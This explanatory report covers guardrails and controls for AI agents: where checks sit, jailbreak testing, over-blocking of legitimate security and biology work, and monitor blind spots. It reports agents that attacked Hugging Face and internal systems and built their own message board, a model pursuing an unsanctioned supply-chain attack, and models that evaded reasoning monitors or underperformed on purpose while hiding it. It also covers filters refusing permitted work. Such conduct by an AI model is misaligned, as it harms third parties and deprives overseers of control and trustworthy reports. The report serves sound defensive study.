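Human-on-the-loop monitoring takes less effort than human-in-the-loop approval but offers weaker protection, because agents can act faster than people can follow. The NCSC suggests starting autonomous work during office hours, when more people are around to watch, and extending it to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

### Stopping the agent

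The NCSC, quoted by Turner, says every operator should be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. This may take more than closing the agent's program. The NCSC also wants operators to be able to cut off the network quickly and interrupt the traffic between the agent and the model behind it.

Closing an agent's program doesn't always stop everything the agent has started. The agent may have launched another program that runs in the background, or scheduled a job to run at midnight. Without a network connection, though, neither can send the company's money or data anywhere.

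The first person to notice a problem with an agent may be an outsider whose server it is contacting. The NCSC encourages operators to make their agents easy to identify, for example by using internet addresses that others can trace to the organisation, so that this outsider knows whom to call.

### Which actions the controls really check

All the checks on tools and arguments work only if the agent's actions pass through them. If a company puts four conditions on its payment tool but the agent's code can also connect to the payment service directly, the conditions may never apply. Toyoda and colleagues set out to measure how often such gaps occur.

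Toyoda and colleagues first listed 15 paths by which an agent can produce an effect. The list starts from the agent's harness, the software around the model that carries out its tool calls. The harness can send a call to a remote tool server, run a tool on the same machine, start another program, write a file directly, open a network connection, hand work to another agent, or schedule a job for later. They then worked out which paths a control can check from each position in the system.

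| Where the control sits | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | Information available to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | The full content of each call that passes through |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | The same |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
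| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files, addresses and processes, with no link to a tool or session |

Programs go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a connection, so a control there covers a lot. But it provides the least useful information. It can record that a program opened a connection to the bank, but not that the agent was supposed to be summarising invoices at the time. It also records the activity of every unrelated program on the machine.

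Controls above the kernel miss five of the 15 paths, even when a company combines them all. These paths include files that the harness writes directly, programs that keep running in the background, and jobs handed to a scheduler. Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks gives the company more information about tool calls, but it doesn't increase the number of paths that are always checked. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified work at the positions with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group.

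These counts come from analysing the designs. To test them, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened direct connections or accessed credentials. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on each control's log. Before each run, they confirmed that the control could block an action it was supposed to block.

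The harness's permission checks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which took effect without any policy decision. ActPlane, a kernel-level research system, checked seven of the other eight actions, allowing six and killing one, but missed one network message and all seven tool calls. Its position in the kernel would in principle let it check 13 paths, but it checked only seven because a kernel control checks only the operations its developers have attached it to.

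Together, harness checks and ActPlane would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The remaining one was a direct network connection, which a closed network blocked in other runs. Toyoda and colleagues didn't run all three controls together, so this total only adds up separate results, but it supports their advice to combine controls at different levels of the system. It also supports the NCSC's advice to close the network by default, since a closed network limits even actions that no policy engine checks.

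The 15 actions tested used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussions with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. They also replayed the same script in every run instead of having a language model choose the actions. This makes the runs comparable, but they don't measure how often a real agent would take an unchecked path.

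"Checked" also means only that an action passed a point where a policy could apply, so the payment to the stranger would count as checked even if the policy engine approved it. A company can use guardscope to test whether its rules apply at all, but it needs a different test to judge whether the rules are good.

### How much to let an agent do

The joint guidance that the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this rules out an agent that pays invoices, whatever controls surround it, and perhaps one that summarises confidential invoices. The guidance also suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. For example, an ordinary program can copy totals from invoices into a spreadsheet without following any instructions written in them.

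The same guidance nevertheless describes how to approve high-stakes actions, so it is evidently also meant for organisations that go further. For them it recommends starting an agent with few permissions, adding more as the operator learns how it behaves, and withdrawing them after failures. The company could give the invoice agent read-only access for a month, then let it prepare payments for a person to send, and then perhaps let it send small payments to established suppliers.

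The NCSC's interim advice is mainly for organisations that have already decided to give agents a lot of autonomy. The NCSC asks them first to settle how much autonomy the job requires, and to write down what is in scope and which red lines the agent must not cross. These limits belong in the agent's instructions too, but the NCSC says instructions alone aren't enough. Software shortens an agent's record of a long task to make room for new material, which can delete a limit such as "never make a payment". The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions. Withholding a permission from the agent sets a limit that shortening the record can't remove.

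## How do layered guardrails fail in practice?

Guardrails can fail without anyone defeating them. A provider may switch them off for a test, or a filter may work as designed and still refuse a biologist's harmless question. These failures have different causes, so fixing one often does nothing for another and can make it worse.

| Failure | What happens | What usually reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | A check examines a harmful request and passes it | Red-teaming, or an attack that somebody traces back |
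| Wrong block | A check stops harmless work | Complaints, if users know a filter was responsible |
| Missing coverage | No check examines the request or action | An incident, or an inventory of the system |
| Lost context | A check has too little of the task to judge it | A second review using the full record |
| Ageing | The model or the topics change but the filter doesn't | A shift in the share of traffic it flags |
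| Outage | The check returns no verdict | Error logs |

### Harm that gets through

An attacker can get past a stack of filters with a single request that every layer allows, and can keep trying until one works. Because filters tend to make the same mistakes, adding layers helps less than you would expect from their separate scores. Testers therefore also measure how much work an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

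The UK government's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for some types of malicious request. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

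This is a large improvement, but the factor of 40 compares two models on selected types of request. The institute also found that safeguards vary between models, so the figure isn't a general rate of progress.

In 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

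Six hours of expert work is not much protection if the resulting jailbreak can be reused. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, it would cost $1,200 to develop, or $12 each if 100 people split the cost. But every use gives the provider another chance to notice the jailbreak, and a successful patch stops it working for everyone. Protection therefore depends on how quickly the provider finds and patches a jailbreak, as well as how long it took to develop. Automation could also lower the cost of development. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

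Results for some newer models are better. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that outside participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hired four private red-teaming organisations and told them which layers had blocked their attempts. None found a jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria.

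OpenAI's automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations. Much of its internal testing used the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which outsiders don't get. One part of the automated work took an estimated 200,000 GPU hours just to run the model under attack. The outside testers' clean result may partly reflect their more limited access and computing power.

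Astra also resists prompt injection better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, allowed 15 attempts at each scenario. The estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra withstood such attacks in an average of 99.79% of queries, but Gray Swan's measure is more relevant when an attacker can try repeatedly.

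The usual remedy is to train the model and its filters on each new attack. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, one of the company's threat analysts calls this "a bit of a whack-a-mole" because nobody can anticipate everything an attacker might try. Her colleague Jeff Crume thinks it will always be a losing battle, but still worth fighting.

### Harmless work that gets stopped

A provider can catch more disguised attacks by blocking a wider range of requests, but this also blocks harmless requests that resemble attacks, which often come from people trying to prevent them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) described building safeguards that are both strong and precise enough for cybersecurity as a major challenge. Anthropic wanted such safeguards in place before giving the public the abilities of its Mythos model, but neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other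 developer had yet built them.

In biology, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra shows the trade-off between strength and precision. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the models with safeguards, while OpenAI measured the models' own responses.

| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |
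| OpenAI: safety score on the most severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In SecureBio's test, the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, but the rate of wrong blocks rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio also counts an answer as a refusal if a panel of models judges that it doesn't really answer the question. In OpenAI's test, the rate of wrong refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

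OpenAI nevertheless says that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. This can be true overall even though Astra refuses more harmless biology requests.

Averages over users hide the same problem. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Fable 5's filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, yet some customers and researchers said it happened on their first message. Suppose 1% of sessions belong to security professionals and biologists, and a filter triggers in 60% of those sessions but only 1% of the rest. The average is:

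0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.59%

A provider could advertise that its filter leaves more than 98% of sessions uninterrupted, even though it interrupts most of this small group's sessions. The group also accounts for 38% of all interruptions. To find this out, the provider has to measure the interruption rate for each profession, or at least for each type of work.

Default safeguards can severely limit legitimate security work. OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that defenders perform, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a security hole is real. Astra completed 2.4% of the exploit tasks with its default safeguards, compared with 92% for users with vetted access. For authorised attack simulations, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Blocking these tasks for unknown users is largely deliberate, because attackers want the same help. But defenders without vetted access lose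 a way to check which holes are dangerous and should be repaired first.

The Executive Brief reports that complaints about Fable 5 spread on social media and the code-sharing site GitHub. IBM's article suggests that the new safeguards could leave security experts "on the back foot". Crume thinks AI companies need safeguards to stay in business, even if these slow the models down.

OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately intended. They could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

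Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted by mistake because each action is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly stops one action in 1,000, independently each time, it will interrupt 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, of tasks with 500 actions. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

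A provider can reduce wrong blocks by writing narrower rules, but this takes time. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It later added detailed exceptions for benign uses. Each exception may also give attackers a description of harmless work to imitate, so the provider has to test the narrower filter against new attacks before releasing it.

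### Actions that no guardrail covered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to Fortune (2026), the agents planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face by themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the agents also breached OpenAI's internal systems, and that researchers later found a message board the agents had built.

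OpenAI's production safeguards were off as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Turning them off makes sense, because a filter that blocks exploits would prevent testers from finding out how well the model can write them. But the test then depends on other controls, especially isolating the environment and monitoring what the agents do.

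OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. It had focused on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered riskier.

OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack. This is plausible, since those safeguards are supposed to stop exploit development. But they might have done so by refusing the benchmark's tasks, which would have made the test useless. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the retrospective tests, so outsiders can't judge how realistic they were. Even if the claim is correct, companies need a safe way to test models without those safeguards.

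During a routine cyber evaluation run by the AI Security Institute, agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target relies on. Scientific American reported that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access in its tests. The institute has since changed the security of its evaluations, but said on 1 October that work remained.

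Training a model to stay within its task can reduce this risk. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planted tempting targets around very difficult ExploitGym problems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on these targets in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked them.

OpenAI says that this test, which had only two planted services, provides limited evidence about how Astra would behave in other tasks. In September the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two tests used different situations, so both results can be correct.

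A more dependable remedy is to restrict what the agents can reach and to monitor every run that uses tools. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for code that models write, and separates higher-risk work from the internet. It designed the network controls so that one compromised component doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, although the figure varies widely. When OpenAI described the new rules in August, many of its workloads were still on hold until they complied.

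Released products also have coverage gaps, as the guardscope tests found for agents' actions. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour by Astra doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces. OpenAI's reason is that the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. This limit probably makes the gap less dangerous.

A provider's guardrails don't cover models that other people run. IBM's article describes GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with no guardrails whose weights anyone can download, as equal to Mythos on benchmarks. The AI Security Institute's cyber tests suggest that it is further behind, performing about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker who is refused the newest capabilities may therefore still be able to use somewhat older ones.

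### Tasks too long for the filter

An agent may work for days and produce far more text than a filter can process at once. Suppose the record of its work is 2 million tokens long and the filter receives only the latest 100,000. The filter then doesn't receive the user's first message, which said that the agent may attack only the company's test server. Without that message, the filter could block an authorised attack on the test server or allow an attack on somebody else's server.

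Some monitors can't connect the parts of a task. For example, certain requests through OpenAI's Responses API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't assemble them into a complete history or automatically pause the conversation. It can only examine each request and send an alert.

The type of information a monitor receives matters as well as the amount. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack one of the planted ExploitGym targets and tested whether monitors would catch it. A monitor that received only Astra's written reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra hadn't been told about monitoring. After OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also received Astra's actions caught them all.

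Outside evaluators can have even less information. When the AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

Giving a monitor the full record solves much of this, but it requires more computing power and more stored data. The monitor can also still act too late. OpenAI's external monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action first, and the company warns that an agent can do harm before the monitor intervenes.

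### Filters that age

A classifier's scores have meaning only relative to the data its developer used to set the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3.09 flags about 0.1% of these requests. If the scores of harmful requests have the same distribution but a mean of 4.37, the threshold catches about 90% of them.

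Suppose the provider now releases a new model but leaves the filter and its threshold unchanged. If the new model's harmless answers score half a point higher, the filter flags about 0.48% of them, nearly five times as many as before. If its harmful answers instead score half a point lower, the filter misses about 22% of them, up from 10%.

Filters that use a model's internal activations are particularly at risk of becoming outdated, which is why OpenAI retrains them for each model. Filters that process text can also become outdated, because people start asking about things that were missing from the training data, such as a new disease, a new programming tool or a newly discovered type of security flaw.

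Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can lose their value when a new model is better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI told two models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This drop did not occur when OpenAI mentioned the monitor without telling Astra to evade it. The result shows what Astra can do when instructed, and isn't evidence that it hides its reasoning in ordinary use.

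Providers can retest every filter before releasing a new model and watch for changes in each filter's flag rate afterwards. But a stable flag rate is weak evidence that a filter still works. The rate can stay the same if the filter misses more attacks but also raises more false alarms, and when attacks are very rare, missing all of them hardly changes the rate.

### When a filter is down

When a filter crashes or responds too slowly, the provider has to choose between letting exchanges through unchecked (failing open) and blocking them (failing closed). Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter is down for an hour. Failing closed would block about 417,000 exchanges to stop roughly four harmful ones.

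Failing open looks reasonable on those numbers if the harm is mild, but not if one of the four could help somebody build a weapon. The average also holds only if attackers don't know about the outage. If they can detect or cause one, they will concentrate their requests in that hour. Failing closed, by contrast, lets anyone who can overload the filter shut down the service for everybody.

If only the second classifier in a cascade is down, the provider can compromise by blocking everything the first one flags and letting the rest through. If the first stage flagged about 5.5% of traffic, as Anthropic's probe did, this would block about 23,000 exchanges in the hour, most of them harmless, while the other 394,000 could continue. A provider could also send flagged requests to a weaker model, or let an agent keep reading files while preventing it from making payments or deleting anything.

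A similar choice arises when a monitor works but nobody can tell whether its warning is correct. In OpenAI's internal system, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system therefore fails closed after a delay. This avoids stopping a long training run for every false alarm, but an agent that can act every few seconds can take many actions before the pause.

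### Finding and repairing a bypass

Developers usually begin repairs when somebody reports a jailbreak, but many researchers have nowhere suitable to report one. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of frontier models with concrete reporting routes. He leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, and even with the contacts this gives him, he finds the process uneven. The companies listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own schedules for repairs and don't guarantee action.

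A shared severity scale would give both sides something more definite to argue about. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a scale with four parts:

- how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker;
- how wide a range of tasks that gain covers;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily others can discover it.

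A jailbreak can rate high on one of the four parts and low on another. One might help with attacks on very secure systems but be useful only to an expert, while another might offer a smaller gain to anyone who copies it from a forum. Anthropic presents its draft as a starting point and has asked for criticism. OpenAI is also working on a common scale with industry partners. It first measures how much forbidden help a jailbreak produces, then how much the jailbreak weakens the model. For cybersecurity, OpenAI screens reports with a small set of exploit-writing tasks before running the full benchmark.

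A common severity scale wouldn't by itself resolve Gleave's complaint about schedules. A company could agree that a jailbreak is severe and still take months to fix it, unless the rating came with a deadline.

The provider then retrains the classifier or changes its rules, and runs regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that they still fail. OpenAI found no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks it tried against Astra, and systematic variations of known attacks produced no successful exploits on its benchmark. These tests can't show how many undiscovered attacks would still work. The AI Security Institute could not verify OpenAI's final repair to GPT-5.5, which shows why outsiders need access after a patch as well as before it.

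Patches can also make filters block more harmless requests. After a reported bypass, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice, so a false alarm was less disruptive than an outright refusal. Anthropic says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, but that doesn't show how much protection the new classifier added.

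A hurried patch is likely to block legitimate requests if the attack resembles ordinary work. Suppose a jailbreak disguises an attack as a debugging request, and the provider trains its classifier on hundreds of variations of it. The classifier may learn to flag debugging requests in general. If it now catches all ten such attacks in a day but also flags an extra 0.2% of a million genuine debugging requests, it blocks 2,000 more genuine requests. A regression test made up only of attacks wouldn't reveal this, so the provider also needs to test the patch on harmless requests that resemble the attack, ideally from people who do that work every day.

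## How do guardrails compare with static access rules?

Most of the differences between guardrails and static access rules follow from the information they use. A content filter works from the wording of a request, and a static rule works from facts fixed before the request arrives. (An agent's policy engine belongs somewhere between the columns below, since people write its rules in advance but it applies them to the details of each action.)

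| | Static access rule | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Information it uses | Who is asking, and what they want to reach | The request and the answer, and sometimes the account's history or an agent's next action |
| Predictability | The same facts always give the same decision | New wording or a retrained classifier can change the decision |
| Ease of audit | A reviewer can read the rule and work out what it allows | A reviewer can only sample decisions and estimate error rates |
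| Typical error | Admits the wrong person with the right key, or lets an approved user do harm | Misses disguised harm, or blocks harmless work that resembles it |
| Running cost | Almost no computing, but staff have to keep roles and lists up to date | From about 1% extra computing for Anthropic's cheapest weapons filter to about 20% for OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents |
| Speed of change | Seconds to cancel a key, but a new rule has to wait until somebody can check the fact it depends on | Minutes if the guard model takes a written policy as input, often weeks if a developer has to retrain it |
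| Effect of a stolen credential | The thief gets all the owner's permissions | Forbidden requests still meet the filter, but the thief's harmless ones pass |

### The four cases under each kind of control

A rule that checks only the key lets in anyone who has stolen it, and a content filter doesn't stop a thief who asks ordinary questions. A spending cap is a much cruder guardrail, but it would have worked better against METR's intruder. Capping that key at $1,000 a day would have cut the loss over the three weeks from about $600,000 to $21,000, whatever the intruder asked, although METR's own researchers run very large jobs and might have hit the cap too. A static rule that accepted the key only from the researcher's server could also have helped. Resellers of stolen access such as Jet Night can get round caps by spreading their customers over many keys, but this requires them to steal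 more keys.

Static access rules do little about a paying customer who asks for help with a crime, unless the provider supplies the model only to partners it has vetted. That restriction excludes nearly all such customers, but it also excludes nearly all other customers.

Static access rules work better than filters when an agent reads an invoice containing a planted instruction, because denying the agent permission to pay prevents the payment even if no filter recognises the instruction. But static rules failed against the Gemini-based agent that guessed a company's password, because a login page gives the owner's access to anyone with the right password.

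Of the four people, the controls should let through only the security engineer who tests her own company's server. A static rule could exempt everyone with her job title from the filters, but it would also exempt anyone who steals her key.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview to 12 companies and then to about 40 more, so they could fix security flaws in their own software before attackers found them. A few people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the plan, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and one unnamed person.

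Fortune (2026) adds that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location from what an earlier leak from the training company Mercor had revealed about Anthropic's practices. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

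If these reports are right, the list of partners was correct, but the group reached the model by a route that didn't depend on it. An address that outsiders can guess doesn't protect anything by itself, and a contractor's legitimate permissions can give access to friends who have none. Content filters probably wouldn't have caught the group, because it reportedly avoided cybersecurity. Monitoring had a better chance, since the group used the model regularly for as long as it had access.

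### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 in its first days and found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about another matter. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, and he told the Secretary he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies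 also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

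**The government's concern.** Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, a complete bypass of Fable 5's filters would give the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had got through those filters. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Lutnick's letter described the danger as use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the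 government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks.

Officials had also begun to doubt Anthropic's access lists. They had approved 111 organisations for Mythos and then learned that the company had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan take this from the *Washington Post*. They also cite a source close to Anthropic who says the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named, says there is no basis for linking it to China.

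Some outside evidence supported the government. On launch day Xander Davies, head of red-teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had jailbroken Fable 5 for single questions within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious agent task. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. A government can also reasonably act before serious harm is proven, because it can lift a suspension later but can't undo an attack on a bank.

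In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new model, since every safeguard in the industry is open to such jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

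Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her. She told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders need to ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic later explained that its filters deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets no further than the margin releases little that is dangerous, and Anthropic considers Amazon's technique a minor jailbreak of this kind. Grading jailbreaks this way is sensible, but the developer sets the boundaries. Anthropic's diagram places finding vulnerabilities beyond the margin, among the ambiguous requests,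 because attackers also need to find them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a bypass by what it has produced or by what it might lead to. The official who spoke to Axios said that other models weren't a national security threat because they fell short of Mythos, so their ability to find the same few bugs didn't help Anthropic's case.

Several facts that favour Anthropic come only from Anthropic. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic described only the discovery of vulnerabilities in its 12 June statement, and the exploit code appears in its 30 June account. The claim that Anthropic refused comes from Sacks and unnamed officials. A source close to the company told Fox Business (*Trump admin says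 Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the first call contained no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

**The return.** On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it does so in more than 99% of cases. (Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, describes the controls as never explained, although Lutnick's letter did give a reason in general terms.)

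### A rule without its fact, and a filter with time to change

Lutnick's order required Anthropic to know users' citizenship, which a login, a bank card and an internet address don't establish. Because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, the company had to block anyone whose citizenship it didn't know, including Americans, whom the order allowed to keep access. A rough check wouldn't have solved this, because even one that was right 99% of the time would admit 10,000 of every million foreign nationals who tried.

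Checking users at login wouldn't have been enough either. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that companies build models into internal tools and agents, so a foreign employee may use Fable 5 without logging in to it.

The law was also a poor fit for the situation. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls. These controls were designed for things that cross borders, but Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) explains that a hosted model stays on servers in the United States while people abroad use it.

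Even perfect enforcement of the access rules would not have removed the bypass. Amazon's technique works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and a spy can use an American's account.

The exemption of 26 June was much easier to apply because it depended on which organisation each customer was, and Anthropic knew that. It also covered those organisations' foreign employees, so nobody had to ask about nationality.

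The filter, by contrast, could change to block the reported behaviour for every user at once. The order lasted only 18 days, including the negotiations. This is weaker evidence for filters than it looks, because Fable 5 was offline the whole time. The blunt rule therefore kept anyone from using the bypass while Anthropic worked on it. If the model had stayed available, 18 days would have been a long time to leave a serious vulnerability unfixed.

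It also isn't clear that the new classifier persuaded the department. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Officials had said from the start that they needed a few weeks to strengthen their own systems, and that time had passed.

### Which threats can written rules decide?

Missing facts also limit the written rules that check an agent's actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) divides dangerous actions into "lexical" and "semantic" threats. A lexical threat has a recognisable signature, such as a command to delete every file on a machine or a private key pasted into a program. A semantic threat looks like legitimate work. For example, an agent uploading a file to the company's approved storage service might be making a backup or helping somebody steal passwords. Yang argues that rules can identify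 lexical threats but never semantic ones, however many rules people write.

A rule based only on the text of an action must treat identical text the same way. If an engineer uses a command to read a stored password and repair a fault, and a thief uses the same command to break in, the rule must allow both or block both.

To test this, Yang started from a system with 170 rules and used sample attacks to guide the writing of an extra pack of rules for cloud systems. Yang then scored both versions on 189 new actions, alongside language models acting as judges. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

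| Type of action | Yang's label | Original rules | With the extra pack | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Semantic | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| Installing software packages | Semantic | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Monitoring, including hard harmless cases | Semantic | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Building and deploying software | Semantic | 36 | 48 | 96 |
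| Cloud identities and secrets | Mixed | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Files and settings | Mixed | 50 | 58 | 79 |
| Persistent shell commands | Lexical | 73 | 77 | 82 |
| All actions | | 48 | 56 | 85 |

Yang's headline claim that the extra rules moved the semantic categories by zero points is true of three of the five. The other two rose by 13 and 12 points, and elsewhere Yang counts them among the categories with stable signatures. The extra rules also cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 52.9% to 33.3% without raising false alarms. An average category has only about 24 actions, so a single action moves its score by about four points. One author's failure to improve three categories also doesn't show that nobody could.

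The argument about identical commands applies equally to language models. A model given only the command has no more basis than a static rule for treating a thief and an engineer differently. Models do better in practice because they can use context, and because many of the commands Yang treats as identical differ in their text, for example in where the data is going.

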